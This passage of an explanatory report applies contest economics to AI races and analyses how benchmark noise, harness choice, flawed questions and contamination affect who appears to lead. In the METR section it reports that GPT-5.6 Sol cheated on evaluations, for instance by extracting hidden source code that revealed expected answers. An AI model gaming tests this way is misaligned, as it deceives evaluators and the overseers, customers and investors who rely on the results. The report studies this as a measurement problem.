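# AI Races When It Is Uncertain Which Developer Is Ahead

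## AI races, rankings and two kinds of noise

In an AI race, a few companies spend heavily to build the most capable artificial intelligence system, and a large share of the reward goes to whichever company appears to be ahead. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They pay for computing hardware, data and research staff, and they cannot recover the money if a rival overtakes them. The reward may be customers, investment, researchers who want to work for the front-runner or, where governments take an interest, a strategic advantage over other states.

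Nobody observes capability directly, so customers and investors go by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and by leaderboards such as LM Arena, which ranks systems by asking people which of two answers they prefer. These measurements contain error, so the top-ranked developer does not always have the best system. Economists have studied competitions with this feature for decades, mostly to understand promotions, lobbying and patents. Their models show how error changes what competitors spend, whether they settle on one plan, and when they stop. The effect depends on whether the error is in the ranking used to award the prize or in what the developers know before they choose.

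### How much the leader gains

The evidence that the leading developer wins most of the customers is mixed. Much of it comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes users' requests to many developers' models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) matched OpenRouter's traffic to LM Arena scores and found that models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the matched tokens (the word fragments used to measure usage). Being near the top therefore helps a developer attract usage, but it is less clear that being first helps more. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold between July 2024 and September 2026, and usage also spread across more developers. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the closed models of the four leading US laboratories (models that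 outsiders cannot download and run themselves) accounted for only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, though their absolute usage was still rising.

Customers respond to quality. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that demand for an improved model rises and then levels off within a few weeks. *State of AI* (2026) found that a 10% lower price goes with only about 0.5–0.7% more usage, which suggests that buyers want something other than a low price. But a new leader gains less because users of a single app often use several models side by side, and because the difficulty of moving established software to another model protects a developer that has lost its lead. OpenRouter's figures are only a rough guide, since they leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar apps directly, and they don't measure capital, talent or strategic advantage.

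A race model can reward the loser as well as the winner. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed firms that reward workers by rank. They showed that investment depends on the spread between the winner's reward and the loser's, while the level of the two rewards affects only whether anyone enters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries racing towards superintelligence, has the same structure. A country that wins safely receives 1 and one that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The prize in an AI race, V, is best read as the spread between the two rewards.

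### Contests and equilibria

In a contest, rivals spend resources they cannot recover in order to win a prize. A contest success function is a formula that turns everyone's investments into probabilities of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare it to a production function, the economist's formula for turning inputs into output, with two differences. The output is a probability, and each developer's investment raises its own chance of winning while lowering its rivals' chances.

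Economists predict what developers will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each developer, such that none could gain by changing only its own plan. In a pure strategy, a developer makes one definite choice, such as a particular budget. In a mixed strategy, it chooses at random among several options with fixed probabilities. The usual motive for mixing is to catch the opponent off guard (Ewerhart, 2021, *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*).

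Suppose developer A wants to launch in the same week as developer B, to bury B's news, while B wants a week to itself. If there are two weeks to choose from and each developer settles on one, one of them will always want to switch. The only equilibrium is for each to choose its week by tossing a fair coin. If both wanted separate weeks, A launching in the first and B in the second would be an equilibrium in pure strategies.

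### Three standard models

In the all-pay auction, the developer that invests the most is certain to win, and every developer pays what it invested. If two developers invest x₁ and x₂ for a prize worth V, developer 1 ends up with V − x₁ if x₁ > x₂, V/2 − x₁ if they tie, and −x₁ otherwise. The ranking has no noise, so leading by one dollar is worth as much as leading by a billion. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, list research and development races among the model's uses. They also show that it can include unequal rivals, because a developer that converts money into results at half the cost behaves as if the prize were worth twice as much to it.

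The ratio contest, which economists usually name after Gordon Tullock, makes the outcome a matter of chance. Developer 1 wins with probability

x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ).

The exponent r sets the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If developer 1 invests 3 and developer 2 invests 2, developer 1 wins 60% of the time at r = 1, 69% at r = 2 and 98% at r = 10. As r falls to zero the contest becomes a coin toss, and as r grows without limit it becomes the all-pay auction. The noise behind the formula is multiplicative. If each developer's score is the logarithm of its investment plus a random term from the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), and the higher score wins, the ratio formula follows exactly. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) gives this derivation, and *Unifying Contests* (Fu and Lu, 2007) proves a similar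 equivalence for contests with several prizes. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) points out that r is the inverse of the spread of the noise in this construction. The formula also implies that a developer that invests nothing is certain to lose to any rival that invests something, however little, which is odd for AI.

The difference-form contest avoids this. Following Lazear and Rosen, each competitor's output is its investment plus noise, so developer 1 wins when x₁ + ε₁ > x₂ + ε₂, or equivalently when the difference in noise, ε₂ − ε₁, is smaller than x₁ − x₂. This happens with probability G(x₁ − x₂), where G is the cumulative distribution of that difference. Normally distributed noise makes G normal, and Gumbel noise makes it logistic. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued for the logistic version because a side that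 commits nothing can keep some chance of success. In one of his examples, a party that invests zero against an opponent's 66 still has a chance of about 7%. He also liked that an extra unit counts most when the two sides are level. As the noise shrinks to zero, this contest too becomes the all-pay auction.

Raman and colleagues use the difference form for AI developers, summing over categories such as coding and mathematics. The developers in their analysis maximise their average win rate in head-to-head comparisons, which differs from the chance of ranking first. A model that users prefer 55% of the time loses 45% of votes, but after enough votes it will almost certainly rank above its rival. The randomness in a single vote therefore overstates the randomness in who leads.

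The choice between the ratio form and the difference form is partly a choice of units. If capability rises with the logarithm of spending, a difference contest in capability can be a ratio contest in money. The difference form is still more practical for AI, because a developer that already has a good model does not fall to the bottom of the ranking when it stops spending, and a head start can be included by adding one number to the formula.

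### Ranking noise, information noise and observation lag

Ranking noise is randomness in how the developers' true relative capability determines who wins the prize. Suppose two chatbots are nearly equal in capability, but voters on a leaderboard happen to favour the weaker one that month, so corporate buyers sign contracts with its developer. This can happen even if the developers know which system is better.

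Contest papers usually use a single noise term to cover both luck in producing capability and error in judging it. Among other sources of noise, Drugov and Ryvkin mention the random arrival of ideas to researchers, which is luck, and the random assignment of reviewers to grant applications, which causes errors in judging. A developer fixing its budget in advance has the same reason to care about both, since either can let a rival that invested less win. The difference matters for policy because a better benchmark reduces only the error in judging.

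Information noise is error in a developer's estimate of its relative position when it chooses what to do. A laboratory planning its next training run can test a rival's public model, but not the stronger one the rival may be testing internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this gap between internal and deployed capabilities by making AI firms' internal capabilities observable only after a deployment lag.

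Either kind of noise can exist without the other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 AI race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which firms can cut safety to raise their score and the highest score always wins. The model therefore has no ranking noise, and its full-information version has no information noise either. In practice, one faulty measurement can cause both. A leaderboard error in January is ranking noise if it drives away a developer's customers that month, and it is also information noise if the developer uses the leaderboard to set its spring budget.

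Observation lag is the delay before a developer learns what a rival has achieved or whether it has stopped. For example, if a laboratory halts work on a dangerous system, its competitor may carry on for months before the news arrives. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm detects its rival's stop after a random delay with an average length of 1/ω, so ω = 4 per year means three months on average. A lag causes ignorance, so it partly overlaps with information noise. Unlike information noise, it also affects the firm being watched, because a firm that would stop if its rival followed has to consider how long the rival will take to notice.

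These distinctions matter because different kinds of noise can push developers in different directions. Suppose developer 1 has a moderate lead and the ranking is already fairly noisy. If the ranking becomes noisier still, an extra unit of investment changes the chance of winning by less, so both developers have less reason to spend. If instead the ranking stays as it was but neither developer can see the lead, each may take the race to be level, which is where an extra unit changes the odds most, and both may spend more. When the two really are level, hiding that fact can reduce spending. Observation lag affects a different decision, which is when to stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms are slower to learn that a rival has stopped, they push the technology further before stopping themselves, because neither can count on a prompt response to its own restraint.

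### A running example

These effects are easier to calculate in a small model with two developers. The prize is V = 1, so all costs are fractions of the prize. A developer that invests x raises its capability by x and pays x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Doubling investment from 0.4 to 0.8, for example, raises the cost from 0.08 to 0.32. Neither developer would invest more than about 1.41, where the cost equals the whole prize.

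Before investing, developer 1 is ahead by the true gap h, measured in the same units of capability. Both developers choose their investments at the same time, a test then gives each of them a score, and the higher score takes the prize. The error in the difference between the two scores follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the score-gap noise. If each score carries its own independent error with standard deviation σ, then s is √2 times σ, because the variances add. Developer 1 wins with probability

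Φ((h + x₁ − x₂)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. Its expected payoff is this probability minus x₁²/2. Developer 2 wins with the remaining probability and pays x₂²/2. This is the difference-form contest with a head start.

The table gives developer 1's chance of winning for several values of its total lead after investment, h + x₁ − x₂.

| Lead after investment | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
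|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 60% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 69% | 60% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 84% | 69% |

When h = 0.5 and s = 1, developer 1 wins 69% of the time if neither developer invests. If developer 2 alone invests 0.5, it draws level, and its chance of winning rises from 31% to 50%. That gain is worth 0.19, and the investment costs 0.125. With s = 2, the same investment would raise developer 2's chance by only 10 percentage points, from 40% to 50%, which is worth less than the investment costs.

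In the basic version, both developers know h and s, and the only noise is ranking noise. Adding information noise means that the developers choose their investments using imperfect estimates of h, while the formula for winning stays the same. Adding observation lag requires a further change, in which the developers act more than once and learn of each other's moves late.

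## How well current measurements show which developer leads

In the running example, the stronger developer's chance of ranking first depends on the size of its lead relative to the score-gap noise, s. For a real benchmark, one part of s follows directly from the number of questions. The rest is harder to quantify because it comes from how evaluators run the test, faults in the questions and the choice of benchmarks.

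### Error from a limited number of questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions its designers could have asked, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8 and n = 500, this is 1.8 percentage points.

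Suppose two models both score near 80% on a 500-question benchmark, and one is truly better by 2 points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference, s, is √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points. The better model then gets the higher score with probability Φ(2/2.53), about 78.5%, so roughly one test in five puts the two in the wrong order. Raising that probability to 95% takes about 2,200 questions, at which point the 2-point lead equals 1.645 standard errors. With 500 questions, an observed gap would have to reach about 5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

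Many important tests have far fewer than 2,200 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes that leading benchmarks for agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) often have fewer than 1,000, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. On a 100-question test, the better of the same two models would come first only 64% of the time.

Independent errors are usually too pessimistic an assumption, because evaluators tend to give rival models the same questions. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard ones, both scores fall together and the difference hardly moves. In symbols,

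Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is large if the two models succeed and fail on the same questions.

The gap between two models' scores depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Two unrelated models that each score 80% would differ in this way on about 160 of the 500 questions, but real models are more alike. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score. Here that is 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 for unrelated models, and it corresponds to differing on about 80 questions. With a 2-point lead, the better model alone is right on 45 of these and the other model alone is right on 35. The better model ranks first 87% of the time, and about 1,100 questions are enough to raise this to 95%.

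When two models take the same test, the error in the gap between their scores is smaller than it appears from their separate error bars. Comparing their answers question by question measures this smaller error but does not change the ranking. An analyst who looks only at the separate error bars will trust the ranking less than they should.

Repeating the test can reduce the error. Language models usually generate answers partly at random, so a model can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several answers per question reduces this part of the error but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering every question twice cuts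 the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The gain can be larger when two similar models answer the same questions. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the analyst uses one answer per question and compares only overall scores. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

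Published error bars can also be too narrow. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages of text, and a model that misunderstands a passage may fail several questions about it. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. If that is right, a reported standard error of 1.8 points should be between 3 and 4.5.

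### Why more questions do not remove bias

A longer test reduces random error but not systematic bias. A bias that shifts both scores equally leaves the difference between them unchanged, so only a bias that favours one model affects the ranking. Suppose the weaker model in the example gains 3 points because its training data included some of the answers, whether by accident or by design. Its expected score is then 1 point higher than the better model's. The table shows the better model's chance of ranking first in this case, again assuming independent errors.

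| Questions | No bias | Rival gains 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5% | 35% |
| 2,200 | 95% | 20% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | under 1% |

With the bias in place, a longer test makes the wrong answer more certain.

### The test set-up

Evaluators run a model inside a harness, the software that passes it the questions, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The choice of harness can change a score by far more than sampling error. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's flagship model under two harnesses on a benchmark of unfamiliar games, which models must work out without instructions. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations,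 using features OpenAI designed for the model.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At the same setting, changing the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was similarly sensitive to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI staff kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarized old material instead of deleting it.

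It is debatable which of these scores is wrong. ARC Prize wants to compare all developers under the same conditions, and believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games through the simple interface. OpenAI recommends the settings that match its own products. A company choosing a product has reason to prefer OpenAI's approach, as long as the evaluator also gives every rival its best settings.

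Comparing scores from different harnesses is harder to defend. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the press was right that Astra led but overstated its lead. If two rivals were closely matched, a mismatch of this size would determine which one appeared to be ahead.

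### How to score cheating

The rule for scoring an attempt can matter just as much. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

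When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual method, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval, from 13 to 11,400, because it left no data for several of the informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

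The interval from 5 to 40 hours covers random error under one scoring rule but not the choice of rule, which can determine who appears to lead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic, while the most generous rule would put Sol in front. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

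These intervals are wide even when there is no dispute over cheating. METR had earlier estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A rival whose true horizon was half or twice as long would fall inside that range.

### Flawed questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public Python projects. A model has to change the code to solve each problem, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a valid solution without a function of that name fails.

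That share of the 138 comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If models could pass those problems only with inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, which would leave only about three points for measuring differences between the leaders.

Every model fails an impossible question, so such questions narrow the gaps between scores without changing the models' order. Contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training, can change the order because developers train on different data. OpenAI's auditors got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

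OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and experienced engineers flagged 34.1%. Yet the best models passed 80.3%, so they must have passed many of the broken ones. One explanation is that some tests check too little and so accept incomplete fixes, which can give a model that writes incomplete fixes the same score as one that writes complete fixes. The engineers chose inadequate tests of this kind as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the pipeline did so in 4.1%.

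OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and it chose which Verified problems to audit based on its own model's failures. The 59.4% figure therefore describes only the hard end of the set. Epoch AI, an independent research institute, also labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 problems. It significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so comparing its scores from before and after that date mixes the effects of better models and better software.

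### Indices that combine benchmarks

Because any single benchmark can mislead, several organisations combine many of them into an index. This averages out some of the errors, but the leaders have often been too close to separate. Tech Jack Solutions reported that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90% interval from 155 to 161, and that the top four models were within three points of one another. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later took first place by one point, 161 to 160. If the errors in both scores were independent and as large as the earlier interval implies, a model that was truly one point better would score higher only about 65% of the time. Both reports are second-hand and predate GPT-6 Astra.

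Indices and benchmarks also differ on who leads. Astra set the record on ARC-AGI-3 with both harnesses, but on 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) had it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points on its Intelligence Index, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Both measurements could still be right. Raman and colleagues found that developers have lasting strengths in particular categories, so changing the weight given to coding relative to mathematics can change which developer leads.

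Some apparent disagreements between benchmarks about which model is better are only noise. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on a multilingual test, so a count of benchmarks would favor Dreadnought. In a paired analysis, however, only the mathematics result is statistically significant, partly because that test has 5,000 questions and HumanEval has 164.

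The designer of an index can account for noise when setting its weights. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) model a designer who wants to encourage useful progress and a risk-averse laboratory. In their model, the best weight for a benchmark question rises with its social value and falls as its results become noisier. This noise includes randomness in training, since two runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce models with different scores.

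### Single votes and ratings

LM Arena turns users' votes into ratings, and a model that leads another by D points wins a single vote between them with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). A 10-point lead gives a 51.4% chance of winning. A 100-point lead, the largest gap at which Raman and colleagues still count a developer as near the front, gives 64%. A single vote between close rivals is almost a coin toss because users ask different questions and like different answers.

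A rating averages many votes, so its error shrinks as votes accumulate. If two models are truly 10 points apart and users compare them directly 1,000 times, the better one wins most of the votes about 82% of the time. With 10,000 votes, it does so 99.8% of the time.

How buyers choose determines whether the rating or the single vote matters for a race. If one large customer signs with the developer at the top of the leaderboard, s is the error in the rating gap, which can be small. If a million users each try both models once and keep the one they prefer, the market splits 51.4% to 48.6%, so neither developer wins the whole prize.

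LM Arena rates each model by combining votes from its matchups against many opponents, and gives each model a single error bar. Wang argues that this loses information, because the error in the gap between two models depends on how alike they are, which separate error bars cannot show. Collecting more votes would make the ratings more precise but would not remove any bias in the voters, such as a preference for a confident tone over accuracy.

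### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public leaderboards leave out the stronger models that developers may be testing internally. This omission can cause a larger error than any of the sampling errors above. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 7 points a month. At that pace, if a developer held a model back for three months, its public score would be about 21 points below what its best model could achieve. By comparison, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same 731 tasks is about 2 points at most.

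If two rivals hold their models back for equally long and improve at the same rate, the public gap is still accurate, but a difference in delay introduces an error. If one rival is two months ahead of its public model and the other is four months ahead, the error is about 14 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose by only 6 points in six months, the same difference would cause an error of 2 points. These figures are rough because flawed tasks and contamination may account for part of the recorded progress.

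Testing by outsiders reduces the uncertainty, though mostly for the testers. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions, but a rival reading the report still learns less than METR did.

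### Which errors can affect the prize

A measurement error changes who gets the prize only if it influences the customers and investors who award it. Sampling error, the choice of harness, flawed questions and the weights in an index can all influence them, because they see the published scores. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. An investor who relied on that article would have overestimated OpenAI's progress.

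A competing developer can protect itself against many of these errors by testing both public models on one harness, discarding broken questions, and repeating the rest as many times as its budget allows. Its own estimate of who is ahead may then be much better than the public ranking, but the developer can still lose customers because of that ranking. In the running example's terms, ranking noise is large and information noise is small.

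Customers cannot buy an unreleased model, so current sales depend on the public versions. Rivals have to guess how good the unreleased model is, and a wrong guess affects only their beliefs and actions. But if the prize does not depend on a release, as when investors or a government reward a developer for what they think it has in reserve, their errors about the unreleased model also affect the prize.

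## Theory: how noise in the ranking changes investment

When a ranking becomes noisier, two equally good developers both spend less, because investment has less effect on who wins. If one has a large lead, more noise can make both spend more, because the laggard gains a realistic chance of winning and the leader then has a reason to spend to protect its lead. The calculations below use the basic version of the running example, with noise only in the ranking.

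### Two equal developers

Lazear and Rosen derived the basic result for workers competing for a promotion, and the same steps apply to AI developers. In the difference-form contest with no head start, developer 1 wins with probability G(x₁ − x₂), so its expected payoff is

V·G(x₁ − x₂) − C(x₁),

where C(x₁) is the cost of investing x₁. If it invests slightly more, its chance of winning rises at the rate g(x₁ − x₂), where g is the density of the noise in the score gap, or the height of the bell curve at that point. The benefit of the extra investment is therefore V·g(x₁ − x₂), and its cost is the marginal cost C′(x₁). The developer's best choice is where the two are equal:

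C′(x₁) = V·g(x₁ − x₂).

Developer 2 faces the same condition with the roles reversed. Since the two are identical, they invest the same amount x in equilibrium, the difference between them is zero, and the condition becomes

C′(x) = V·g(0).

Each developer invests until its marginal cost equals the prize times the density at zero of the noise in the score gap. The density matters because a little extra investment can change the winner only in a near-tie, and near-ties are common when the density is high.

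In the running example, the marginal cost of investing x is x itself, and the density of the normal curve at zero is 0.399/s. Each developer therefore invests 0.399V/s.

| s | Investment by each | Cost to each | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

In the middle row, developer 1 does worse if it changes its investment from 0.4 to either 0.5 or 0.3. Raising it to 0.5 increases its chance of winning by 4 percentage points, which is worth 0.04, but adds 0.045 to its cost. Cutting it to 0.3 saves 0.035 but reduces its expected winnings by about 0.04.

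Equal developers invest the same amount, so each wins half the time however noisy the ranking is. They therefore prefer a noisy ranking, which gives them the same chance of the prize for less money. A larger prize raises investment. Because investment depends on the ratio of the prize to the noise, V/s, it stays the same if both double. In Lazear and Rosen's model, employers deliberately widen the pay gap between winner and loser when luck plays a larger part. Nobody sets the prize in an AI race, but if the market grows faster than the noise, investment will still rise.

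The formula applies only if there is enough noise. In the running example, it applies when s is at least about 0.5. With much less noise, there may be no equilibrium in which each developer settles on one level of investment.

### When one developer is ahead

Suppose developer 1 starts with a lead of h. It might seem that the leader would relax, or that the laggard would either give up or try harder. In this model the two invest exactly the same amount. Developer 1 chooses x₁ so that C′(x₁) = V·g(h + x₁ − x₂), and developer 2 chooses x₂ so that C′(x₂) = V·g(h + x₁ − x₂). The right-hand sides are identical, so developers with the same costs must choose the same investment. The lead stays at h, and both invest the x that solves

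C′(x) = V·g(h).

In *A General Framework for Studying Contests*, Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2019) prove that two competitors with the same costs, prize and technology have an equilibrium with equal investments, even if one is more skilled on average or has more variable luck. A small extra investment changes the result only if the two would otherwise have tied. In a tie, the extra investment is worth the whole prize to whichever competitor makes it, and it costs each the same amount, so both have the same incentive to make it.

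The table shows the running example with h = 1. The last column gives the chance that the final scores are within 0.1 of each other.

| s | Investment by each | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of a near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 98% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 84% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 69% | 3.5% |

With s = 0.5, the laggard draws level only if luck favours it by two standard deviations. That is rare, so neither developer has much reason to invest. With s = 1, one standard deviation of luck is enough. Close finishes become more than twice as common, and both developers invest more than twice as much. With s = 2, luck easily overturns the lead, but it also often leaves the scores so far apart, in either direction, that a bit more investment would not have changed the winner.

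For normal noise, g(h) is exp(−h²/2s²)/(s√(2π)), which is greatest when s = h. More noise therefore raises investment while s is below h and lowers it once s is above h. For a jump from s to a larger value s′, investment rises if

h²(1/s² − 1/s′²) > 2 ln(s′/s).

Drugov and Ryvkin give this condition too, although their working paper leaves out the factor of 2. They also show that the reversal can happen with curves other than the normal. The area under a density curve is always 1, so if extra noise lowers the curve in the middle without widening its range, it must raise the curve somewhere else. If one developer's lead is of a size where the curve rises, the extra noise makes both developers invest more.

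A noisier ranking hurts the leader and helps the laggard. As s rises from 0.5 to 2, the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.97 to 0.68, while the laggard's rises from 0.02 to 0.29.

At the turning point, s = h, the better developer ranks first 84% of the time. Making the ranking more accurate increases investment up to that point and reduces it beyond that.

On the 500-question benchmark discussed earlier, a developer with a true 2-point lead comes first 78.5% of the time. If the prize depended only on that benchmark, and investment raised scores as it raises capability in the running example, lengthening the test would increase investment up to about 800 questions and reduce it beyond that. At 2,200 questions, where the better model comes first 95% of the time, investment would be about a quarter lower than at 500. A more precise benchmark can therefore increase or reduce investment, depending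 on how far apart the developers are.

### Why variance is the wrong measure of noise

When the noise is normally distributed, a larger s means more noise in every relevant sense. Other distributions are harder to compare, and Drugov and Ryvkin show that variance can be a poor guide to how they affect investment.

Suppose luck follows one of two distributions, both running from −1 to 1. The triangular distribution has density 1 − |x|, so luck near zero is common and extreme luck is rare. The other has density |x|, so a competitor is usually very lucky or very unlucky. A test harness that suits some models well and others badly could produce errors of this second kind. The variance is 1/6 for the triangular distribution and 1/2 for the other, but two equal developers with the running example's prize and costs each invest 0.67 under both.

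The reason is that equal developers tie when they have equal luck. The density of such a coincidence is

∫f(x)²dx,

where f is the density of each developer's luck, and it comes to 2/3 for both distributions. Under the distribution with density |x|, each developer's luck is far from average, but the two are often lucky together or unlucky together, which brings their scores close. Variance measures how far luck strays from the average. What matters for investment is how concentrated it is, wherever the concentrations lie.

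Collision entropy measures this directly. It is defined as H₂ = −ln ∫f(x)²dx, and it is high when two independent draws seldom coincide. For two equal developers the equilibrium condition becomes

C′(x) = V·e^(−H₂),

so higher collision entropy always means lower investment. Drugov and Ryvkin credit this two-player result to Gerchak and He (2003).

With four developers, the two distributions no longer give the same investment. Each developer has to beat the best of three rivals, and that rival has usually been lucky, so investment depends on how luck is distributed near the top of its range. Very good luck is rare under the triangular distribution, which makes a tie at the top less likely. Investment is therefore about 14% lower than under the other distribution, even though the triangular distribution has the smaller variance.

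Drugov and Ryvkin use a stricter test, the dispersive order, to rank two kinds of noise for any number of equal developers. One distribution is more dispersed than another if the distance between any two of its percentiles, such as the 10th and 50th, is at least as large as the distance between the same two percentiles of the other, and larger for some pairs. They prove that noise X leads to lower investment than noise Y for every number of competitors and every division of the prize among the ranks if and only if X is more dispersed. Increasing s makes a normal distribution more dispersed in this sense, so the running example's results for equal developers do not depend on using variance to measure noise. The test cannot rank two different distributions that cover the same finite range, such as the pair above.

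These results also assume that every developer's luck follows the same distribution. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. Developer 1's luck follows an exponential distribution, where small values are the most common, and developer 2's is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Both average 1, so the developers are equally good in expectation. If developer 2's range widens to between 0 and 2, each developer's investment rises from 0.38 to 0.43. The wider range includes the small values that developer 1 draws most often, so ties become more likely.

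### Unequal costs and unequal returns

Developers invest different amounts when their costs differ. Suppose neither developer has a head start, but developer 2 pays twice as much for the same progress, perhaps because it rents its computing hardware at a higher price. Its cost is then x₂² instead of x₂²/2, and it invests half as much as developer 1.

| s | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 1's chance of winning | Each, if costs were equal |
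|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 74% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 58% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.20 |

Developer 1's own costs have not changed, but when s = 0.5 it invests 0.65 instead of 0.80, because its rival is weaker and a close finish is less likely. When s = 2 this effect almost disappears, because luck leaves the result uncertain despite the difference in costs.

*Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) finds the same pattern in a broad family of two-player contests that includes the ratio form and the difference form. Both competitors invest less if the weaker one becomes weaker, and the gap between their investments widens if the stronger one becomes stronger. The paper also shows that the equal-investment result of Bastani and colleagues can fail even when the competitors have the same costs, if several kinds of luck affect performance or if the competitors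 use different technologies. Both conditions are plausible for AI laboratories, which differ in their chips, data and training methods.

When the cost difference is large, noise can raise spending just as it does with a large head start. This is easy to see in the ratio contest, where each developer's spending in a pure-strategy equilibrium is

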